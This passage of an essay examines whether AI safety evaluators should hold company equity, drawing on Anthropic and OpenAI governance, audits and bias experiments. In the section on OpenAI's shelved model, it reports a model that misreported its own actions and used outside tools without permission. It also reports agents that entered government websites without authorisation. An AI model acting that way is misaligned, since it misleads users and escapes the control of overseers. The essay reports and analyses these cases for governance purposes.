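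A costly signal also works only if the speaker cares about the money at stake, so the evaluators whose sacrifice is most convincing are also the ones whose judgment the money is most likely to distort. Greenblatt thought equity would be a good way to pay evaluators if all of them were incorruptible altruists, but noted that their sacrifice might then impress colleagues less because they would not care much about the money. He added that a reputation for not caring about money might itself make them more believable. He concluded that AI companies, given their actual situation, should pay risk evaluators in cash.

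A warning that could lower the value of the evaluator's own shares may be more convincing to colleagues than to the public. In a later online discussion of equity at Anthropic, one participant argued that the public struggles to tell what is in an AI company's interest. Many people believe that companies talk about human extinction because it is good for business, so they would not see a warning as a sacrifice. The participant thought that someone addressing the public should therefore have no financial interest. Colleagues know how a delay affects the value of their shares, but they may still misjudge the sacrifice if they do not know how much equity the evaluator has already sold.

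### Standing among colleagues

Greenblatt's comment contained another argument for equity, which does not depend on what a warning reveals about the evaluator's beliefs. If evaluators are ordinary employees on ordinary terms, colleagues will see them as part of the group and feel some loyalty to them. Evaluators will also be less likely to see themselves as members of a rival "AI safety" tribe. The rest of the staff may then be more willing to accept a verdict that costs the company a great deal.

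This argument has some force at Anthropic, where a 5% fall in the shares from the offer price would cost an employee with the average holding about $2.2 million on paper. Someone who has just lost that much may find it hard to accept the decision of a colleague who has lost nothing. The participant in the later discussion imagined an evaluator with equity telling staff that they were all in the same boat and had to do what was right anyway, an appeal that an evaluator paid in cash could not make.

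But an evaluator who belongs to the group has more reason not to disappoint it, as well as more influence over it. Greenblatt himself counted this attachment to the company among the things that could distort an evaluator's judgment. Equity is also only one source of belonging. An evaluator paid in cash can still sit with the research teams, use the same tools and earn as much as they do. To justify the financial conflict, equity would have to add a good deal more acceptance, and neither Greenblatt nor his critics had any measurement of how much it adds.

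### An employee who does not notice the effect

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, announced that he was moving to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity. An Anthropic employee who also held equity then defended the practice, drawing on personal experience.

The employee often argued inside Anthropic for steps that would cost it money, and could not recall thinking about the equity while doing so. The employee said that pledging half of the equity to charity had been an easy decision, and that someone whose actions really followed the value of their shares would put far more effort into reducing their taxes. Friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job seemed to the employee to be much stronger sources of bias.

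Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences their decisions, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect. Psychologists have run experiments on this kind of unnoticed bias. The employee accepted that the risk was real and that outsiders could reasonably remain unconvinced, but still felt sure that equity accounted for a tiny fraction of their own bias.

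Another weakness of the employee's memories as evidence is that they come from occasions when the employee had already decided to argue for something costly. If equity distorts judgment, it probably does so earlier, when someone reads an ambiguous result and concludes that there is nothing to argue about. The employee would not remember those cases as disputes.

The evidence about taxes is better, because it concerns what the employee did rather than what the employee noticed. It shows someone who does not spend much time trying to get richer. But a person who is careless about tax forms can still be slow to accept that a favourite project worth millions to them has failed a test. One volunteer on an internet forum is also weak evidence about the several thousand other employees, and any who had noticed that their equity swayed them would have had good reason to keep quiet. The employee made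 no claim about these colleagues and allowed that they might vary a lot.

### Equity that will go to charity

Many of Anthropic's staff intend to give much of their money away, and for some of them this is the main reason to accept equity. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though the pledges are not legally binding. One estimate put those pledges at $37.8 billion in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. At November's valuation of $1.5 trillion, they would have been worth about $150 billion, less any dilution from new shares. This money could save a great many lives if it goes to effective charities, and an evaluator who refuses equity gives up the chance to add to it.

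The employee who defended equity concluded from these sums that someone who wants to fund the same causes as their colleagues has a reason to want the colleagues' shares to rise in value, even without owning any. The employee estimated that this reason was 99% as strong as the charitable incentive of someone with equity. Taking away one person's shares would therefore hardly change that person's charitable interest in Anthropic's success.

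This is a good objection to the claim that cash pay would leave an evaluator with nothing to gain. If the shares fell by 5%, the founders' pledges alone would lose about $7.5 billion, and a cash-paid evaluator who cared about the recipients would mind. But the objection doesn't justify the equity that an evaluator will keep. Someone who has pledged half can still become rich on the other half. An intention to give away most of the rest does not count as a pledge, since the owner can change their mind.

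An evaluator who made a binding pledge to donate their whole stake would still want the stock to rise, though for someone else's benefit, but their incentives would be better in one respect. A purely selfish stockholder would reject a costly delay that removed only a small chance of disaster, however many outsiders the disaster would kill. A donor who wants to save strangers' lives should count those deaths and would usually choose the delay.

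The donor still has to estimate that small chance, though, and wanting to fund a good cause gives them a respectable reason to estimate it low. People usually feel some shame about bending a judgment to enrich themselves, but they may feel much less when the money would help children with malaria. The pledges also give people who have never worked at Anthropic an interest in its share price, because charities that hope for the money, including some that work on AI safety, would receive less if the price fell.

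### Why Carlsmith accepted equity

Carlsmith's reply to Scholl is more useful than most defences of equity because he conceded so much. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for leaders, and that employees could lose a lot if their company made a decision as large as leaving the race to build advanced AI. He said equity could bias what employees believe, for instance about the results of a safety test. Separately, it could lead employees who saw the danger clearly to choose what was best for stockholders over what was best for the world.

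Carlsmith accepted that refusing equity would go far towards solving the conflict of interest and would let outsiders see that it was gone. He was also not inclined to defend the company. In the post announcing his move, he estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

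He weighed this against what he could do with the money, including donating some of it. He guessed that many people who share the values of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, should be glad that some Anthropic employees had not refused equity, depending on how much those employees gave and to whom. He said he also gave weight to personal reasons, as he wanted financial security, the freedom to change careers or pay for his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He noted that a cash salary would not have removed every pressure, since an employee might keep quiet to protect that as well. He compared several pay policies and was unsure which he would want companies to adopt in general.

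He planned to accept the equity for now and keep reconsidering as he learned more about the job. If his view of the pros and cons, his influence at Anthropic or the wider situation in AI changed, he would sell the equity, give it up or find some more complicated arrangement. Meanwhile, he would try to live so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose their value. He acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

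The last of these precautions is useful, because losing $1 million is less frightening to someone who never planned to spend it. The promise to reconsider is weaker because it has no set date or level of influence, and Carlsmith himself decides whether the time has come while he still has the equity. Waiting also makes the equity harder to give up if the company does well. Investors valued Anthropic at about $350 billion in early 2026, so a share grant worth $1 million then would have been worth roughly $4 million at the November offer price, before allowing for dilution by new shares. If an employee gains influence as the company grows, giving up the equity becomes a larger sacrifice as it becomes more important.

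Carlsmith helps shape how Claude behaves but has no formal power to approve a release, so his reasons for taking equity are more persuasive for a researcher in his position than for the RSO. One participant in the discussion still cared more about Carlsmith going without equity than about the other employee doing so, because it might one day matter that someone with his standing could speak about Anthropic without an obvious conflict of interest. The other employee had once considered irrevocably giving away all of their equity for much the same reason. This reasoning is the reverse of Greenblatt's costly signal, because it assumes that people will trust a warning more if the speaker has no equity to lose.

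### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The best real example for defenders of equity came from OpenAI in September 2026. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it would push on with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

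The decision had a commercial cost, and the company announced it the day before its annual developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models and that investors already seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. If equity reliably silenced safety staff, these researchers would have kept quiet or failed to persuade anyone. The case therefore disproves the most extreme version of the argument against equity, though Scholl claimed only that equity creates a conflict of interest, not that nobody would ever overcome it.

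It is much less clear whether a person with equity made the final decision. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and the decision to the company, without naming who made it. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. Under OpenAI's published rules, the decision would normally fall to Altman, who received no equity in the 2025 reorganisation, or to someone he designates. If Altman made it and still had no equity, then equity-paid staff gave the warning and a chief executive with no direct share in the company acted on it. Critics of equity could cite this as an example of their own proposal working.

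OpenAI's procedures may also explain the decision better than anyone's resistance to money does. For the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of a model. Jain said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests the researchers had some standard to compare it with. If the company sets a clear standard before it sees the results, an evaluator has less room to read them favourably, so the evaluator's equity matters less. This is close to the arrangement aysja wanted.

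Shelving the model probably cost employees much less than a long halt would have. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, according to Jackson. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Earlier interruptions had also been short. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after a security incident that summer, and held back a large training run for longer, until 28 August. Staff who took part in August's tender offer had already sold some of their equity when the release was cancelled, and the others had no public share price to show them what they had lost.

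Holding the model back may have been good for stockholders. OpenAI had just disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Beaumont reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model known to overstep its permissions could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so staff with equity had a financial reason to be careful. The harder test would be a profitable model with a small chance of causing a disaster that mostly harmed other people.

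We cannot infer from one shelved model how many others should have been shelved. Suppose that evaluators without equity would block ten of every hundred doubtful releases, and that equity reduces this to seven. The bias would let through three models that unbiased evaluators would have stopped, yet the public would still see seven cases of a company putting safety first. Because unbiased evaluators would be only about 1.4 times as likely to block a given doubtful release, a single blocked release is weak evidence that evaluators are unbiased. Mistaken approvals are harder to count, because they look like any other release until something goes wrong.

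OpenAI's sacrifice did not convince everyone outside the company either. Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI had scrapped the launch to attract attention and investment. Jackson disagreed and thought the decision was probably right, but found it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. A rival such as Anthropic might take advantage of the delay, and companies further behind, such as Google and Meta, had even stronger incentives to ignore safety concerns and release their newest models.

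## The case for moving the decision to outsiders

Even if OpenAI changed how it pays its researchers, the company would still decide for itself whether to release its models, which worries Jackson. A safety officer on a cash salary who finds that the company must stop building new models may be recommending the end of their own job, which is a financial loss even for someone who owns no shares. On this view, no employee can be financially disinterested in the largest safety decisions, so people the company does not employ should make them, or at least have the power to block them.

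Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its safety policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. In the meantime, auditors and standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements. But this is advice for the whole industry, and Anthropic still decides for itself whether a threshold has been met.

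### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced the trust in 2023 as a body of five members. In October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed the four members as Stubbs; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

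A fixed fee would not tie a trustee's income to any one decision, but the fear of losing the post might. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's managers therefore cannot drop a trustee who causes trouble, unless the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October, allows it.

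A trustee can still gain from the company later. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Such a job normally comes with equity, so a trustee who hopes for one has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives who could offer it. Cuéllar may never have thought about this while he was a trustee. A rule that trustees must wait two years before taking a paid post at Anthropic would remove the doubt with few drawbacks.

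Trustees also do more than supervise. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic expected him to contribute to its economic research and other work. Contributing would give him no stake in the share price, but it would make him less of an outsider than someone who only reads the company's risk reports.

Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, yet none of the four trustees in October had made a career in it. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was one of the original five but left in 2024 to work for the US government. Mowshowitz thought the trust still looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Such trustees can probably tell whether executives followed a sound process, but they would need advice from somebody else to judge whether a test of bioweapons skills was too easy.

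Anthropic regularly briefs the trustees on model training, test results and safeguards. The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

The trustees have much less say over an ordinary release, because they receive the risk report after the executives have approved it and can reject it only if marginal risk analysis plays a major role. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers.

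Demanding a review does not suspend a release. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the trustees and asks for public comments within 30 days, so the comments may arrive 37 days after the trustees see the report. The report may also come late, because a model released just after one report might not appear in another for six months. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model, but that analysis does not need the trustees' approval.

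The trustees' greatest power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board. In principle, those directors could order the company to hold back a model or replace a chief executive who refused. The trustees cannot give such an order themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

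In early October the trust did not have a working majority on the board. One of its four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to loops. Of the six remaining directors, the trust had chosen three and stockholders had chosen three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, and his shares alone would probably not have counted as a conflict under Delaware's test. If the six directors had split along these lines over a release, a founder with an enormous stake in the company would probably have made the decision.

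The directors whom the trust elects are not necessarily disinterested either. Anthropic uses that word for the trustees, and listed American companies commonly pay outside directors partly in stock. Any financial interest the directors have matters because the board has its own safety and risk committee. The committee's members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

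Stockholders may also be able to override the trust. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. They hold a great deal of equity, and they would have most reason to act after the trust had made an expensive decision. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expected the real test of Anthropic's structure to come when pursuing the public benefit became costly.

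### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has given an outside committee more direct power over releases. Its four-member Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). The chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and can question technical evidence better than most company directors could. Altman left the committee in 2024.

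In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a central part of the agreements that let OpenAI reorganise. California's agreement allows the committee to stop a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to weaken the committee without a dispute with the state.

Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a model until certain safeguards were in place. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. This secrecy makes the committee hard to judge. If it has never asked for a delay, that may be because every model was safe, or because the members were too timid or too poorly informed to object.

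All four members sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. That board chooses its own members, so OpenAI's executives cannot formally dismiss Kolter, although Altman has a vote on the board. OpenAI said in 2023 that its independent directors owned none of its equity. But that statement only described the directors at the time, and a rule barring future members from owning shares would give more protection.

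A committee member with no personal shares still has the foundation's wealth to think about. At OpenAI's August 2026 valuation, a holding the size of the foundation's original 26% was worth about $220 billion, and a 5% fall would have cost the foundation $11 billion. Kolter would lose none of this money himself, but a director who wants to fund good causes faces the same temptation as an employee who has pledged equity to charity.

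Anthropic's trustees have less of this problem, because the trust's special share has no economic value. Anthropic has promised 5% of its stock to a new charitable fund, but Kahn described the fund as separate from the trust.

Business ties can also create a financial interest without equity in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the committee in 2024, ran Quora, whose chatbot service Poe sells access to models from OpenAI and its rivals. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses. Neither tie shows that a member's judgment was biased. Judging whether either member was disinterested would require knowing how much his other business could gain or lose from a delayed model.

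Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and see the information the board receives on safety decisions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Without staff, the committee's four members, who have other jobs, must rely on OpenAI employees who hold equity to choose the tests and summarise the results.

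### Anthropic's conflict rule for outside reviewers

Anthropic's strictest conflict-of-interest rule applies to the outside reviewers of its risk reports, who cannot stop a release. The rule bans financial interests for the reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the review and everyone above them in the organisation. None of these people may have a family member, romantic partner or housemate who works at Anthropic. Anthropic also avoids reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on continued work with AI companies.

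Suppose a university laboratory agrees to review a report. The biologist who reads it owns no Anthropic stock, but the laboratory's director owns 100 shares, worth $8,300 at the offer price. The laboratory cannot do the review until the director sells them, yet the RSO may approve the same report while holding any amount of stock. When Anthropic went public, each co-founder, including the RSO, sold about 34,000 times as much stock as the director owned.

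The ban has some gaps. It names only stakes in Anthropic, but a reviewer with OpenAI shares might gain from a harsh report. It lists relatives, partners and housemates, but not close friends. A non-profit reviewer may also rely on donors who own Anthropic stock, and this will become more common if the founders keep their promise to give away most of their wealth. Anthropic's general requirement that reviewers have no conflicts of interest could cover some of these cases, but only if someone at Anthropic decided they were conflicts.

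Anthropic could defend treating reviewers and executives differently on the grounds that their jobs differ. A review is useful to the public only if the reviewer has no reason to flatter the company. A chief executive has to consider customers, rivals and the payroll as well as safety, and investors usually want the chief executive to own shares. The reviewer's independence might also compensate for the chief executive's stake, since someone with nothing to gain would be checking the chief executive's work.

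This defence is weaker because the check does not always take place. Unless the trustees ask for a review, Anthropic must obtain one only if a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a model that can automate AI research, and its public version must omit so much that outside researchers could not judge the risk. Even then, the reviewers' only power is to criticise the report publicly.

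GovAI objected that Anthropic still largely assessed itself under the February 2026 version of the policy, which did not yet let the trustees demand a review. It suggested that Anthropic could at least promise to get the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

The defence also overlooks that the chief executive and the RSO decide two separate things, whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company should do about the risk. A company can reasonably want its executives to decide what to do. But Anthropic also asks outside reviewers whether the assessment is adequate, and a financial stake could distort an executive's answer in the same way as a reviewer's. Anthropic could leave the release decision to its chief executive and still require the person who certifies the assessment to own no stock.

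### Audits required by law

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 under SB 315, which became law in July 2026. It is the first state law to do so, according to a explanation the law firm Morrison Foerster published that month. Anthropic already voluntarily commissions an outside review about once a year, but its board could end the practice by changing the policy.

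Annual audits cannot be used to approve each model before release, because the companies release several a year. If a company breaks its own rules in approving a model, the auditor may not report it until long after the model has reached the public. The prospect of an audit could still make staff more careful, since they would have to show an outsider how they reached each decision.

The value of an outside audit also depends on what the auditor examines. Anthropic's voluntary annual review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. A company could complete every step, pass such a review, and still misjudge a dangerous model. Anthropic's detailed conflict-of-interest rule applies to the reviewers of its risk reports, not to the firm that checks its procedures.

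An auditor with no equity in a developer can still have a strong financial interest in the audit's result. Suppose a developer chooses its audit firm, pays it $20 million a year and can replace it next year. A harsh audit could cost the firm all of that income. For SB 315 to produce disinterested auditors, "independent" has to cover fees and reappointment as well as shares. A state could solve most of this problem by choosing the auditor itself and billing the developer. Regulators of financial auditors have long experience with such rules.

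### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI once gave people without equity the final say over the whole company. When it created its profit-making subsidiary in 2019, it allowed only a minority of the non-profit's directors to hold a financial stake in the subsidiary. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the non-profit's mission.

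On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Three of them, D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outsiders without equity. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and had a financial interest in the company.

Microsoft offered Altman a job, and OpenAI's staff threatened in an open letter to follow him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat on the board.

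The staff had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of roughly $1 billion of their equity, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, up from about $29 billion early that year. An equal split among all employees would have given each about $1.3 million. The sale would probably have collapsed if most of the staff had left, and it went ahead after Altman returned.

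But the staff had other reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, and the directors had barely explained his dismissal. Some employees later described pressure from colleagues. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said staff had believed the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately. Some wanted to save it because they were about to make money from the share sale, and others because they loved their team or believed in the work. She thought some also feared retaliation if Altman came back without their support.

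We can't tell from the number of signatures which motive mattered most. If money was the main one, employees with little equity should have been less willing to sign than those with millions of dollars to sell. But more than 90% signed, which left little room for a difference between the two groups. Microsoft also promised to match the pay of anyone who moved there, so the staff may have expected to recover part of what they would lose by leaving.

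According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between him and the board rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors were not deciding whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. Staff might have reacted differently if the directors had held back a dangerous model and shown them the test results.

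The episode is still a warning for Anthropic's trustees, who depend mainly on their power to choose directors. If those directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the staff, whose equity averaged $43.9 million each at the offer price, could threaten to leave as OpenAI's did. OpenAI's committee can take the less drastic step of delaying a model. A six-week delay would cost the staff far less than losing their chief executive, so they would have less reason to revolt. A limited power to delay releases may restrain a company more than the power to replace its leaders, because outsiders can use it without risking the whole company.

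### What outsiders know and what they depend on

The directors who dismissed Altman had also struggled to find out what OpenAI was doing. Toner said in the same interview that the board had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Outsiders can block a release only if the company tells them about it beforehand.

Outsiders usually see what the company's employees have chosen to measure, even when the company keeps them informed. Staff decide which tests to run, how hard to push the model and which results to report. If equity makes staff slightly too ready to stop testing, their report will contain that bias even if the trustee reading it has no equity. The trustee can reject a weak argument but may never notice that an experiment is missing. Giving an outsider only the final approval would therefore leave much of the conflict of interest in place.

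Some outsiders therefore run their own tests. One of the best known is METR, a California non-profit that evaluates advanced models. It relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. An AI company cannot punish METR by withholding a fee, but it can still deny METR access to its next model, which would severely limit what METR could evaluate.

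METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how a company can use this advantage. METR had about four weeks with the model before its release. OpenAI's legal and communications staff required the right to review and approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said that its other published reports had not needed OpenAI's approval. Anthropic's policy offers reviewers better terms. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

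Even if an evaluator refuses fees from the companies it tests, its staff may still hold equity in them from earlier jobs. Evaluators often hire from AI companies because few other people know how to test the newest models, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Anthropic's rule would exclude anyone with a stake in the company from reviewing its risk reports. An evaluator could go further and ban all its staff from owning shares in any company it tests.

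Outside reviews also tend to come late. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, along with METR's review. The report mainly concerned Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. If METR had found a serious mistake, Anthropic could have withdrawn the model or improved the next one, but it would have been too late to delay the release. Anthropic now says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trustees consider a report, and that it may later require this.

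Evaluators who work inside the company, as Anthropic has proposed, could see problems earlier, but they would need employees to speak to them freely. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. The dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

Outsiders may also be too cautious. A trustee who blocks a harmless model loses no money, but one who approves a model that later helps to kill people will feel responsible for the deaths. If Anthropic is right that a pause by a careful company can let a careless one take the lead, needless delays could make the world less safe as well as costing stockholders money.

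A company could limit this danger by letting an outside committee delay any release for 30 days and extend the delay only after publishing its reasons. If a lead over rivals halves every six to twelve months, as PitchBook estimates, a company that made no progress during those 30 days would lose between 6% and 11% of its lead. That is a substantial loss for a false alarm, but the company could recover from it, and the committee would have time to order tests that the company's staff had not run.

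## Whether a financial stake distorts expert judgment

Paying safety officers only in cash would cost AI companies something, so it is worth doing only if owning equity changes how people judge evidence. Researchers have studied similar questions for more than thirty years, though with students, accountants, lawyers and bankers rather than people who evaluate AI models.

Experimenters can choose at random who has a reason to want a particular answer and measure the resulting bias directly, but they can rarely put more than a few dollars at stake. Studies of company records cover people with far more to lose. But companies don't grant equity at random, so it's hard to separate the effect of the equity from the reasons for granting it.

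### How people read evidence when they want one answer

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments they had run with colleagues. In one, 160 students read the evidence from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. The experimenters randomly assigned half the students to act as plaintiffs and half as defendants. Before negotiating a settlement, each student privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than the defendants', although both sides had read the same evidence.

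In a later version, some students learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence. The gap between the two sides' guesses was about $6,900 in this group, compared with about $18,600 among students who knew their side from the start. Only 6% of the pairs who learned their side late failed to settle, compared with 28% of the other pairs. If the students had just been adjusting their answers to suit their side, the timing should have made little difference. Babcock and Loewenstein concluded that the bias came from selective evaluation of information, meaning that people who already know which answer they want give more weight to the facts that favour it.

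A safety officer with equity is in the same position as the students who knew their side from the start. Suppose a few novices do surprisingly well at planning a biological attack with a new model's help. The officer might check whether those novices had hidden laboratory experience, but not whether the novices who did badly were tired or careless. Checking the successful novices is good practice, but checking only them makes the model look safer than it is.

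In a field study described in the same review, teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania negotiated pay by citing what comparable districts paid, and each side tended to choose comparisons that suited it. Judging whether a threshold has been crossed also depends on comparisons. For example, OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021 and Anthropic against its rivals' systems, and more than one choice of tools or rivals may be reasonable.

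The students in the lawsuit had both taken a side and had money at stake, so we cannot tell from these experiments which of the two caused the bias. The difference matters a great deal to a company choosing between cash pay and outside decision-makers, because cash pay would address only the financial stake.

### Auditors and role-players

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tried to separate the effect of money from the effect of taking sides. They first gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors at a Big Four firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that they had been hired by the company whose accounts they were judging, and the other half read that they had been hired by an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working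 for the investor.

This difference is modest, but a few words on a questionnaire were enough to produce it. The auditors had no real client and gained nothing by approving the accounts. They also had good reason to be careful, because their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had recently shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". If safety officers were biased to the same degree, they would approve eight more of every hundred doubtful models than people working for someone outside the company would.

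In the second experiment, 112 people negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. The agents first gave their clients a valuation, then wrote a private one for the experimenters, who offered them $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents apparently could not drop the view they had taken for their clients, even when doing so would have earned them more.

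The agents also underestimated how much their role had influenced them. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $130,000 on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In a third experiment with the same task, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were. These results make it hard to rely on staff's reports that equity does not sway them, even when those reports are honest. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call this process "moral seduction" and say that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

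The second experiment also compared three kinds of pay. Some agents received a fixed $9, some received more if their client got a better price, and some could earn a bonus that the client awarded afterwards. The kind of pay did not significantly affect the private valuations. In the third experiment every agent received a fixed fee, and the sellers' agents still valued the company about $5 million higher than the buyers' agents did.

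This weakens the case for cash pay, because it suggests that an officer on a fixed salary may still favour the employer. But the sums were tiny, with an agent earning only an extra $1.50 if the client got a price $3 million better. The experiment also had only 56 agents, divided among six combinations of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a fairly large effect.

Moore and colleagues suggested, but did not test experimentally, that money may distort private beliefs less than loyalty does because it gives people an easy explanation for their behaviour. Someone paid to argue for a high price can think "I did it for the money" and go on believing that the price is too high, while someone who argues for it out of loyalty has no such excuse and may come to believe that the price is justified. If this is right, safety officers who want the share price to rise for the sake of their colleagues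 or a charity could deceive themselves more thoroughly than those who want the money.

### Cash and stock-like pay

*Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?* (Magilke, Mayhew and Pike, 2009) compares cash with equity more directly. An audit committee is the group of directors who oversee a company's financial reporting and its outside auditor. In a laboratory market, participants playing committee members received pay with no link to the share price, a bonus tied to the wealth of current shareholders, or a bonus tied to the wealth of future shareholders.

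Participants with no stock-like pay were the most objective. Those with a bonus tied to current shareholders' wealth favoured reports that helped current shareholders at the expense of future ones, and those with a bonus tied to future shareholders' wealth did the opposite. All three groups had the same role, so loyalty to an employer cannot explain the difference. This is the best experimental support for cash pay, although participants may have knowingly chosen biased reports to earn more, without their judgment being distorted.

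*Incentives for dishonesty* (Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues, 2017) also measured deliberate dishonesty, among professional internal auditors at two conferences in Germany. Internal auditors are employees who check their own company's work, so their position is similar to a safety officer's. Each auditor had three minutes to find the ten mistakes in a list of 30 sums, and then scored another participant's attempt. On average, the auditors overstated the other person's score by about 16% when their pay depended on their team's results, and understated it by 22% when they were competing with that person. Most reports were truthful, so the averages reflect misreporting by a minority of auditors. The same researchers later repeated the experiment with students and got similar results.

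Equity resembles the team pay in this experiment because a favourable report also benefits the officer's colleagues. People may find such a report easier to justify to themselves, or feel less responsible for it. But the sums in the experiment were either right or wrong, and an officer who would never misreport a score might still be too quick to call an ambiguous result harmless.

In a survey of internal auditors, neither incentive pay nor owning the company's stock visibly affected their willingness to extend their checks when the evidence called for it, even if the result might hurt the company's earnings. A sizeable proportion were reluctant to do so. The researchers used a method that hid each person's answer, so the auditors had little reason to lie. The result deserves some weight because a safety officer faces a similar question when deciding whether to ask for another six weeks of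 tests. But the auditors were reporting their own behaviour, and hiding their answers could not correct a bias they had not noticed.

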